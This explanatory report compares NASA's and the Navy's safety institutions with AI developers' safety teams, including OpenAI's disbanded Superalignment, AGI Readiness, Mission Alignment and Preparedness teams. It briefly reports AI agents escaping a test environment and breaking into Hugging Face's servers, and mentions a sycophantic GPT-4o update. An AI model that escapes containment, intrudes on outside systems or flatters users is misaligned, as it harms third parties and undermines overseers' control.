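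### How the reforms came undone

The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Within six months of the accident, the agency had set up a new office at its headquarters in Washington. It also moved Shuttle management there from Houston, to make it harder for the space flight centres to keep problems to themselves. Flights resumed in September 1988, after 32 months of redesign and testing.

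But the reform was incomplete. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the head of the new office did not get direct authority over safety work, and the centres kept their own safety staff, who still depended on other programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation.

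In early 1991, less than three years after Shuttle flights resumed, NASA announced that it would save 3 to 5% of the Shuttle's budget each year for five years. One reason was a perception that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that the many layers of safety inspection had become bloated. The Shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the Shuttle fell from 120 to 12.

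In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, described the Shuttle as a "mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight by NASA and a smaller safety organisation. The next year NASA signed a contract that transferred much of the safety work to a private company. NASA later cut the number of compulsory inspection points by more than half.

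In 1996 the agency also moved the Shuttle's management back to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that NASA had used this structure before Challenger, and that the structure that replaced it had worked for ten years without a mishap. NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin, listened to these arguments several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing to check for damage, but managers refused. On February 1 the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that three problems from the time of the 1986 Challenger accident had returned: too little concern when equipment behaved unexpectedly, a silent safety programme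 and pressure to keep to the schedule. The manager responsible for the safety of the whole Shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but they only listened and agreed.

The reforms were reversed in stages. The retreat on cost began five years after Challenger, about when a coal mine in Madsen's study would have returned to its usual level of danger. The change in management structure lasted ten years.

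### Why success removes the reminders

Between the two accidents the Shuttle flew 87 missions without a disaster, but this was weaker evidence of its safety than it seemed. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that estimates of the Shuttle's reliability ranged from 97 to 99%. It calculated that at 98%, NASA would have an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights.

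The same calculation shows how little a run of safe flights can prove. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, 87 safe flights in a row would be almost impossible, so the record did rule out a risk that high. But such a run would happen about 17% of the time if the risk were 2%, and about 42% of the time if it were 1%. A 1% risk per flight is very high for a vehicle that carries seven people, yet staff could easily have worked on the Shuttle for ten years without seeing anything go badly wrong.

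The Shuttle's flight record made people more confident than it should have, partly because they counted near misses as successes. The designers had intended that no foam would hit the spacecraft. When foam first hit it, engineers decided that the damage was tolerable. That decision became a precedent, and each later strike that did no serious harm seemed to confirm it. The same had happened with the O-rings before 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls this the normalisation of deviance, and compares the engineers' idea of acceptable damage to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit whatever had happened last.

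In October 2002, two missions before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than they had given similar ones. The deadline they set for fixing the problem fell after the next launch, and they then postponed it until after the following one, which was Columbia's. A near miss like this can warn people of danger without a disaster, but only if they recognise it as a warning. Madsen's 7% for minor accidents suggests that they seldom do.

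Good safety work makes the lessons of an accident easier to forget. When inspectors catch a fault, the flight goes well and nobody sees what would have happened without them, but their salaries still appear in every budget. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* reports a similar explanation from Polidoro, who thinks early success in preventing another failure gives companies a false sense of security. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let a tester's unease block a launch could weaken in the same way. If the company kept the promise and avoided such failures for several years, its managers would have a growing number of delayed launches to complain about and no recent failure to remind them why they had agreed to the delays.

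### Had NASA forgotten, or did schedule and budget win?

The simplest explanation of the Columbia accident is that NASA forgot what it had learned from Challenger. Another explanation is that people there remembered the lessons, but leaders with too little money and too many deadlines overruled them. The two explanations call for different remedies, because the second describes a lack of authority rather than a lack of knowledge.

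There is plenty of evidence for the rival account. Several people could have told NASA's leaders what Challenger had taught. O'Connor cited the period before Challenger and lost the argument. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was removing the checks and balances that kept crews safe, and called this the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that Kraft's view of the Shuttle smacked of complacency. The director of Kennedy threatened to resign over staff cuts. In 1999 a review team warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk.

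NASA was also under budget and schedule pressure. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, partly because NASA had to cover overspending on the International Space Station from the same funds. Managers were also trying to launch a section of the station by February 2004. The manager who chaired the meetings about Columbia's foam strike was due to help run the next mission, which a long investigation would have delayed. The same manager had admitted in an email that NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly after the October strike was "lousy".

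But this account does not explain the foam decision very well. Shuttle managers seem to have sincerely believed that foam was a maintenance problem. Even after the accident, the head of the programme doubted that foam had caused it. Before Challenger, worried engineers had written increasingly urgent memos about the O-rings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing similar about foam. NASA did not use its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers, and its staff consulted its database of lessons only occasionally. Few of them had any reason to see that they were repeating the mistake made with the O-rings.

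The Shuttle programme had also lost expertise. Engineers at Boeing, a contractor, used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage to Columbia. An experienced team at Huntington Beach in California had always done this work, but Boeing had recently moved it to Houston, and few of the team were willing to relocate. In October 2002 the programme had predicted that the move would make missions riskier until the end of 2003. It made a plan for the transition but carried out only part of it, and the replacements' training was uneven.

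Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The California team might have warned them not to trust the result, but nobody asked. The knowledge still existed, as it often does after a reorganisation, and the engineers could have got it with a phone call. NASA had identified the risk of losing that knowledge only three months earlier, but did not connect the warning with the foam analysis.

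Both accounts are therefore partly right, but about different lessons. Challenger had taught NASA that it needed independent safety staff and central control of the Shuttle. People remembered this, but leaders overruled them. NASA never made its safety staff fully independent, so it can hardly have forgotten that reform. Challenger had also taught that surviving a fault many times does not make it safe, but the people who assessed the foam seem not to have had that lesson in mind. The two failures also made each other worse. Budget cuts removed experienced staff who might have noticed the pattern, and because nobody noticed it, there was less reason to resist the cuts.

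### What the US Navy did differently

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with two Navy programmes that also run dangerous machines where failure can kill everyone aboard. Naval Reactors, a joint body of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on American warships. By 2003 those reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy started the second programme, SUBSAFE, to prevent submarines from flooding, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy also limited how deep each submarine could go until inspectors had recertified it. The loss of a second submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968 led to renewed efforts.

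| | The Navy's programmes | NASA's Shuttle programme in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Past accidents | Extensive training based on the Thresher and the Scorpion | No training built around its own accidents |
| Reasons for rules | Naval Reactors records the history of the reasons for every technical requirement | A voluntary database of lessons, which few people consulted regularly |
| Exceptions to rules | SUBSAFE managers need approval from the owners of the requirement and from the body that checks compliance | More than 3,200 waivers for critical parts, over a third of them with no review in ten years |
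| Money | SUBSAFE is relatively immune to budget pressure | Safety staff depend largely on the programme they oversee |

Several of these practices remind people of the risks even when there has been no recent accident. Between 1996 and the Board's report, Naval Reactors gave a seminar on the Challenger accident 143 times, to more than 5,000 people. It used NASA's accident because its own reactors had never had one. The programme also expects leaders to look for disagreement. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves.

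Other practices protect against the loss of people. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, longer than the lessons of a fatal accident lasted in the coal mines Madsen studied. Senior headquarters staff regularly move into field posts, which keeps them familiar with how the work is done. The programme also records why each requirement exists, so a newcomer who finds one inconvenient can check the reason before asking to relax it.

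O'Connor knew the reason and gave it, so a record of reasons would not have been enough. The Navy also separates the people who own the safety requirements from those who have to meet a budget and a schedule, so a programme manager who wants to save time cannot waive a requirement alone. The Board considered this separation crucial and recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with its own funding and the sole power to grant waivers.

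The comparison covers only a few organisations, and the Board chose the Navy's programmes because they had done well. Much of the Board's information about SUBSAFE came from an admiral's presentation and a joint study by NASA and the Navy, which may have been less critical of the Navy than an accident investigation would be. The Navy also had advantages that NASA lacked, including steadier funding. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the Navy's record is due to the seminars, the long terms in office or the separate authority. The case for separate authority is probably the strongest, because it addresses the one thing that NASA's many warnings had failed to change, which was that the managers who received them could still decide to go ahead.

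## Why does safety work at AI developers come to rest on a few people?

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office but never gave its head direct authority over safety work. Similarly, technology companies have often published AI principles and hired people to apply them without giving those people the power or money to make product teams comply. The work then gets done only where someone can persuade colleagues to cooperate, and a successor can't inherit the goodwill that person has built up.

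*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how safety work comes to rest on a few people. The study covered people who worked on problems such as unfairness and lack of transparency in AI products. Teams that test models for catastrophic risks may be in a different position, and there is much less evidence about them.

### Who took part in the study

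In 2022 the researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They listed 85 professionals to approach, found others through referrals and LinkedIn, and contacted more than 150 people. They interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI, and gave an outside view of the ethics staff.

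Many people declined to be interviewed, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and others because company lawyers had advised them not to take part. This could have biased the sample in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk, while those under the most pressure may be too afraid to. Four of the 25 who agreed would not let the interviewer record them. The interviews are good evidence of how the work was done, but they cannot show how common each problem was.

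### Policy without authority

Ali and colleagues explain their findings as decoupling, an idea the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. An organisation under outside pressure may adopt a policy to look respectable and then carry on much as before. A school principal can announce a new teaching method, for example, but is seldom in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. Later researchers also used the term for cases where staff follow a policy but it doesn't produce the intended result. For example, OpenAI ran its release tests on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but they did not stop its release.

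Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics especially likely to show this second gap, partly because its results are hard to measure, but they found that policies, practices and results all failed to match one another. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, and senior managers had supported the work enough to create ethics teams. But senior managers had rarely made ethics reviews compulsory, set aside money for them or let the ethics staff insist on changes before a launch. A former engineer said that no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. One director, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted the company's fairness team and thought that a small team could not audit every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the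 company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ethics staff therefore had to win over one product team at a time. A worker whom the researchers call Dave asked around to learn whose opinions mattered in a team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Others tried to persuade product teams to pay for ethics work from their own project budgets.

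These methods often worked, but not consistently. Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. As a result, a product got more scrutiny if its developers already cared about the problem, even if other products were more likely to do harm.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

Product managers controlled the time and money for each project, and senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind. Ethics staff found it easiest to change a product at the design stage. But teams often consulted them only after training the model, when any serious objection would delay the launch.

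Company targets made it harder still to argue for a delay. Product teams had targets for figures such as revenue or monthly users, and their members' promotions depended on meeting them. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, was asked to help show that the company would lose more if it left its platform alone than if it slowed it down. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship. People who work on catastrophic risks would find such evidence even harder to provide, because the losses they want to prevent have not happened yet.

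James also had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had learned. Knowing this might have kept him from repeating projects that others had tried. He thought the constant reshuffling came from engineering culture, in which managers experiment with their staff much as they would with a website.

Reorganisations are especially damaging to people who rely on persuasion. A safety officer who can block a launch keeps that power when the product manager changes, but someone like Dave has to find out who matters in the new team and earn their trust. Reorganisations also affect people who are looking for help. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study of how companies consider disabled people when they build AI products, describes a manager who had found an accessibility expert to help the team, then lost the contact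 through a reorganisation and layoffs. Even if the expert had stayed at the company, the team's transactive memory would have been out of date.

### How the work drives people out

When an organisation leaves a duty to volunteers, the volunteers also bear the risk of carrying it out. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, and then to have to become a whistleblower, with no protection and without the seniority to make such decisions. The company lost him because it had left so much of the ethics work to him.

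Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several companies, felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, but had to stay diplomatic in response to comments she found hostile.

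People outside ethics teams also fear speaking up. At a 2024 workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson listed common reasons why people keep safety concerns to themselves, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Formal authority would not remove all of these reasons, but it would make raising a concern part of somebody's job, so colleagues would be less likely to take it as a personal attack.

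### Has this changed since 2022?

Responsible AI was a very small profession when Ali and colleagues began. Rismani and Moon (2023) interviewed 14 people with responsible AI jobs in 2021 and early 2022 for *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*. They collected no demographic information, partly because so few people held these jobs that it might have identified them.

The profession has since become more established. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual advocates usually started the work and improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and committees that oversee several departments. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

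Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. That count covers the whole period, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk, but Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that still found it. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams and insecure jobs. Many work beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, which leads to burnout. Companies seem to have been quicker to create posts than to give them adequate budgets and authority.

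Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews, and only three observed people in their usual work setting. Staff may know that their company has a new procedure without knowing whether it changes any decisions, so interviews are better at detecting new procedures than decoupling.

### Teams that work on catastrophic risk

Nobody seems to have published a comparable interview study of the teams that test for catastrophic risks at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. These teams are probably better off than those in Ali and colleagues' study. Their employers talk about such risks in public, and a safety framework commits a developer to particular tests and thresholds, so the testers do not have to persuade each new product team that testing is needed. In Ali and colleagues' study, engineers who agreed to test for fairness would ask what score they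 had to reach, and there was often no clear answer.

But developers write their own frameworks and can change them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some companies have revised their frameworks when a model crossed an earlier risk threshold or a new regulation took effect. A revision may be an improvement, but because thresholds can be changed, someone still has to defend the inconvenient ones.

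Headcounts give a rough idea of how many people could do safety work at AI developers. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

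The first three companies said the figures were too low but would not supply better ones. Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Public profiles certainly miss some people, though Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows and people with vague job titles. Even if it had missed two in three safety staff, the true share would be only about 10%.

A small share does not prove that the work depends on a few people, however. A team of 119 could withstand many resignations if its members can do one another's jobs. It may still depend on a few people if only two of them understand the biology tests and only one knows how the monitoring system works. Finding out would require a count of how many people can do each task, which none of these companies appears to have published.

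### Growth, secrecy and the market for researchers

Frontier developers also face pressures that most of the companies in Ali and colleagues' study probably felt less strongly. One is rapid growth. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that Anthropic grew from 1,929 employees in 2025 to 4,747 in 2026. At least 59% of the 2026 staff must therefore have joined after the 2025 count. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's filing for its share sale gives about 5,300 employees at the end of September. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evans (2026).

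In the codfish plant that López and Suñé studied, new workers lowered the average experience on the line even though the veterans stayed. Growth also weakens personal influence. If a safety researcher knows someone in every product team and the number of teams doubles, they will know people in only half of the teams unless they make new contacts. The newcomers have also never seen the researcher turn out to be right, so they have less reason to listen.

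The market for researchers adds to the turnover. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in 2026 the leading companies hire from the same small pool, pay is very high, and people often move between rivals. One start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, lost four of its co-founders within a year. Axios notes that such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. It also reports, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. If that worry is justified, it matters a great deal for safety work that depends on people volunteering to do it.

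How often safety staff move is less clear. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports a 2025 calculation by the venture firm SignalFire that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI and 1.17 at Google. These ratios alone are weak evidence about retention, because a company that loses 5% of its engineers a year and hires 13% has about the same ratio as one that loses 20% and hires 54%. They also cover engineers in general, and safety staff may be more loyal to their employer's mission or quicker to leave if they lose faith in it.

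Secrecy limits how many people can learn what an expert knows. A developer has good reason to restrict access to a test about biological weapons, because the questions could help an attacker, and a model trained on them would get a misleading score. But each restriction leaves fewer colleagues who could take over the expert's work. Companies are presumably even more cautious because employees often move between rivals. Apple, for instance, is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from Apple employees who were applying for jobs there.

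Secrecy also makes the problem harder to study. In October 2026, Palisade Research released interviews with AI company staff about their views on the risk of human extinction. According to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, most such interviews are with former employees because companies discourage current ones from talking, mainly through cultural pressure.

AI itself may be reducing the supply of successors. The share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to a company study described in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees in Anthropic's research departments were working 19 hours for every human hour. An expert with that much help may not need an assistant, but an assistant is often best placed to take over. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that employees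 now ask its AI model, Claude, many questions they would once have asked a colleague, and that some get fewer chances for mentoring as a result. Deng and colleagues found that mentors and peers are an important source of training in responsible AI, so losing those chances could eventually leave fewer people able to do the work. None of these figures is specific to safety teams.

### The case for relying on individuals

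Some dependence on individuals is probably unavoidable at first, because nobody can write a routine for a problem that nobody has noticed. Ali and colleagues draw on a theory of institutional change in which new practices begin with people who identify a failing, propose a remedy and build support for it. Deng and colleagues describe a history that fits this theory, in which advocates improvised first and formal procedures followed a few years later. New regulations in the same period also gave companies a reason to act, so the change was not due to the advocates alone.

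Personal influence can also achieve things that a formal post cannot. Kate got people to listen by offering help, and a product team might have told her less if she had been able to stop its launch. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their formal procedures were turning into box-ticking. Even computer security and privacy, which Ali and colleagues' interviewees cited as having well-established processes, rely on enthusiasts within software teams.

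*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, includes "curmudgeons and critics" among the things that make organisations safer. It also argues that safety practices make a difference only if the surrounding authority and incentives allow them to. This seems right. Developers have good reason to hire people with initiative and tact, but the benefits of those traits don't justify denying those people authority. A head of testing with the power to delay a launch can still be charming, but will have less need of charm the day before the launch. Colleagues may hide things from someone with power, but a developer can reduce that risk by keeping some advisers who have no say over launches.

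### Signs that a developer has moved on

A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that had started to make the change. These companies required an impact assessment at the beginning of each new product, and a committee had to review and approve any product classed as a sensitive use. Starting such a review doesn't depend on personal relationships between the ethics team and the product team.

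Because of decoupling, the existence of a procedure is only weak evidence. A record of launches that safety staff delayed or changed would be better evidence, especially if some of the objections came from new or junior staff. It would also help to know who pays for the tests, whether product managers' targets include safety, and whether every safety task still had an owner a week after the last reorganisation. A developer might never delay a launch because it catches problems early, so its records should also show changes made at the design stage.

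Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. That sample is too small to support any general conclusion, but a developer could easily ask a hundred of its own product managers, chosen at random, whether they have heard of such a team and whether they know who can stop their launch.

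Outsiders can seldom check any of this. The Singapore Consensus notes that audits of how AI organisations manage safety are still uncommon, and the companies in Olson's column would not say how many safety staff they had. The simplest way for a company to check would be to have its head of testing take a month's leave during a launch, with no phone calls, and see whether it takes the deputy's objections as seriously as the head's.

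## What happened when AI developers lost safety leaders or broke up safety teams?

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up a fourth, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI reassigned most of the work internally. The clearest losses were several people with the standing to object and a promised share of computing power, which the first team reportedly never received. It is much harder to establish what knowledge OpenAI lost, because outsiders can see who leaves but not what the remaining staff no longer know.

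The end of a team can mean different things, so it helps to ask separately what happened to the people, the task, the written rules, the team's authority and the resources the company had promised.

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. This was a large promise, because computing power is OpenAI's main expense and experiments on advanced models need a lot of it. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent the training method that made language models useful for conversation.

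Both resigned in May 2024, about ten months after the launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike said the company had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported that the team never got its 20%, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's newsletter about the AI industry.

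OpenAI failed to deliver the promised computing power while both leaders were still there, so their departures did not cause the loss. The failure seems to have been one reason Leike left. Outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its pledge, and nobody inside seems to have had the power to enforce it. A less prominent successor would probably not have got the computing power either, since even a co-founder could not.

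John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the work but left for Anthropic that August. Other staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. This is one critic's estimate, but OpenAI has not published a better one.

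Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, infers from the resignations that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety. Salib argues that people who think AI could be catastrophic would give up jobs at the leading developer only if they had concluded that they could achieve little there. Leike publicly gave much the same explanation for leaving. The argument fits Sutskever less well, because in November 2023 he had voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then changed sides and never returned to the office. He might have left after that even if OpenAI had still been committed to safety.

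### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI next broke up the team that advised it on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, mainly to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

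Brundage's farewell message gives more detail than most about what happened to the work. The economic researchers moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, but Brundage did not say which (Fortune, 2024). He was also transferring some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

The message also contains rare evidence about the will to raise concerns. Colleagues had told Brundage they were sad to lose someone so willing to speak up. Brundage replied that people overestimate the downsides of doing so, and that they had an obligation to do it themselves. This was good advice, but a departing employee can hand over a project more easily than a willingness to raise concerns. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, also resigned, and TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety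 concerns about a human-level AI* reports that one reason was that the culture had changed since many pivotal staff left.

Mission Alignment did not last long either. Altman announced the team in September 2024, and its job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke it up in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", then told colleagues in July that he was leaving after nine years.

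Any project that Brundage gave Achiam in October 2024 therefore lost its new team after about 15 months and its new owner after 21. Outsiders cannot tell whether Achiam had finished the projects or passed them on by then, but the sequence shows why naming a successor is not enough to make a handover last.

Few of the people who had worked with Brundage in the early days were still at OpenAI to answer questions. The Obsolete Newsletter found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 still worked there in late 2024. That is equivalent to about 30% leaving each year, not far below the 37% in the coal industry that Madsen studied. The sample is small, and several of the authors left together to found Anthropic, so this is only a rough indication of how quickly a group of colleagues can leave.

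### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or attack computer systems. The team's work was much like the biology test in the opening example. Its rules are in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI moved the team's first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. In spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Candela gave up management to become an "intern" on a team developing healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic more than ten months later, in February 2026, and held the post until July.

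Each of the three led the team for less than a year, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight. But all three moved to other jobs at OpenAI, so their successors could still have asked them questions. How much the successors did so is unknown.

Authority may have been harder to pass on than knowledge. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the authority belonged to Mądry rather than to his post.

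OpenAI changed the structure of its preparedness work as well as the leadership. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. The company had also put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees that decides which safeguards a model needs. The group's leader serves for one year, which the company said balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. The first leader, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years.

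That month OpenAI also published a new version of the framework, which Candela had helped to prepare. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, was glad to see an update but pointed out that the company had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models given extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Without such tests, a developer may underestimate what a determined user could get a model to do. The written rules remained in place after the change of leader, but they became weaker in at least this respect.

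### Did OpenAI disband the team?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

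OpenAI responded that it had not disbanded the team. In a statement quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. By August 18 the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

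The two accounts agree that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness, that different people are responsible for different kinds of risk, and that the work continues. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro remained at OpenAI to study AI that can improve itself.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the remaining specialists still form a team. They could both be right, because the specialists could lack a separate unit but still count as a team in OpenAI's sense of having the same boss. It is also unclear how much of the change was new. The arrangement closely resembles the one OpenAI's spokesperson described in April 2025, so either OpenAI rebuilt a central team after that and then broke it up, or part of the break-up had already happened by then.

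Neither side has given the details that would settle this, such as whether the specialists share a budget and whether one person still compares the results on all the risks before each release. Jain is responsible for all of safety systems, the department that includes this work. Unless a deputy has taken over Scandinaro's duties, what was Scandinaro's full-time job is now only part of Jain's.

Comparing a model's results with a safety framework takes judgement. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as a "High" risk for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". After the attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. The people who wrote the threshold and applied it to earlier models could presumably explain it best. By October, at least two people who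 had worked on the framework, Candela and David Robinson, were no longer in those jobs.

| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | May 2024 | October 2024 | Early 2026 | Disputed; lost its head in July 2026 |
| People | Both leaders resigned | Brundage resigned; the others joined various teams | All seven changed teams; Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 | Specialists stayed; Scandinaro changed jobs |
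| Task | Alignment research continued under new leaders | Economic research went to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment | No successor known | Divided by subject under the head of safety |
| Written rules | None known | None known | The company's mission | The framework, which OpenAI revised in 2025 and still used in July 2026 |
| Promised resources | 20% of computing power, reportedly never delivered | No public promise known | No public promise known | No public promise known |
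| Authority | Probably rested on its leaders' reputations | Advice to executives and the board | Probably only influence | Decisions on safeguards moved to the Safety Advisory Group by April 2025 |

The entries on authority are the least certain, because OpenAI has published little about what these teams could stop. The last entry suggests that Preparedness lost less power in July 2026 than the headlines implied, because a committee already had much of that power.

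### A dedicated team or safety work everywhere?

The argument about Preparedness is part of a wider argument about where in a company safety staff should work. Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment. In a memo that Wired reporter Zeff obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case in August, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

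Specialists who work beside a model's developers are more likely to hear about a problem while there is still time to fix it. The late consultations that Ali and colleagues describe support this view, as does the gap between OpenAI's researchers and its release tests in the GPT-4o episode.

Having a separate team also does not guarantee influence. Superalignment was separate and still could not get its computing power. Preparedness still had a full-time head when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the reported break-up cannot have caused that incident.

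One argument against spreading the work out, made by Constantin, is that nobody may see the whole picture. Suppose a new model scores just below the thresholds for hacking and for improving itself. Each specialist could reasonably approve it, but a model that nearly reaches both thresholds may be more worrying than one that exceeds only one. The Hugging Face attack combined hacking with escape from a test environment and coordination between agents, so it did not fit neatly into one subject. If OpenAI's subject leads all report to Jain, Jain can combine their findings, but also has many other things to do.

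The other objection is about the safety teams' independence. aidatumpoint points out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is in charge of the research that produces new models, so safety staff who want to delay a model may have to persuade a superior whose own work would suffer. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem when they depended on the Shuttle programme for money.

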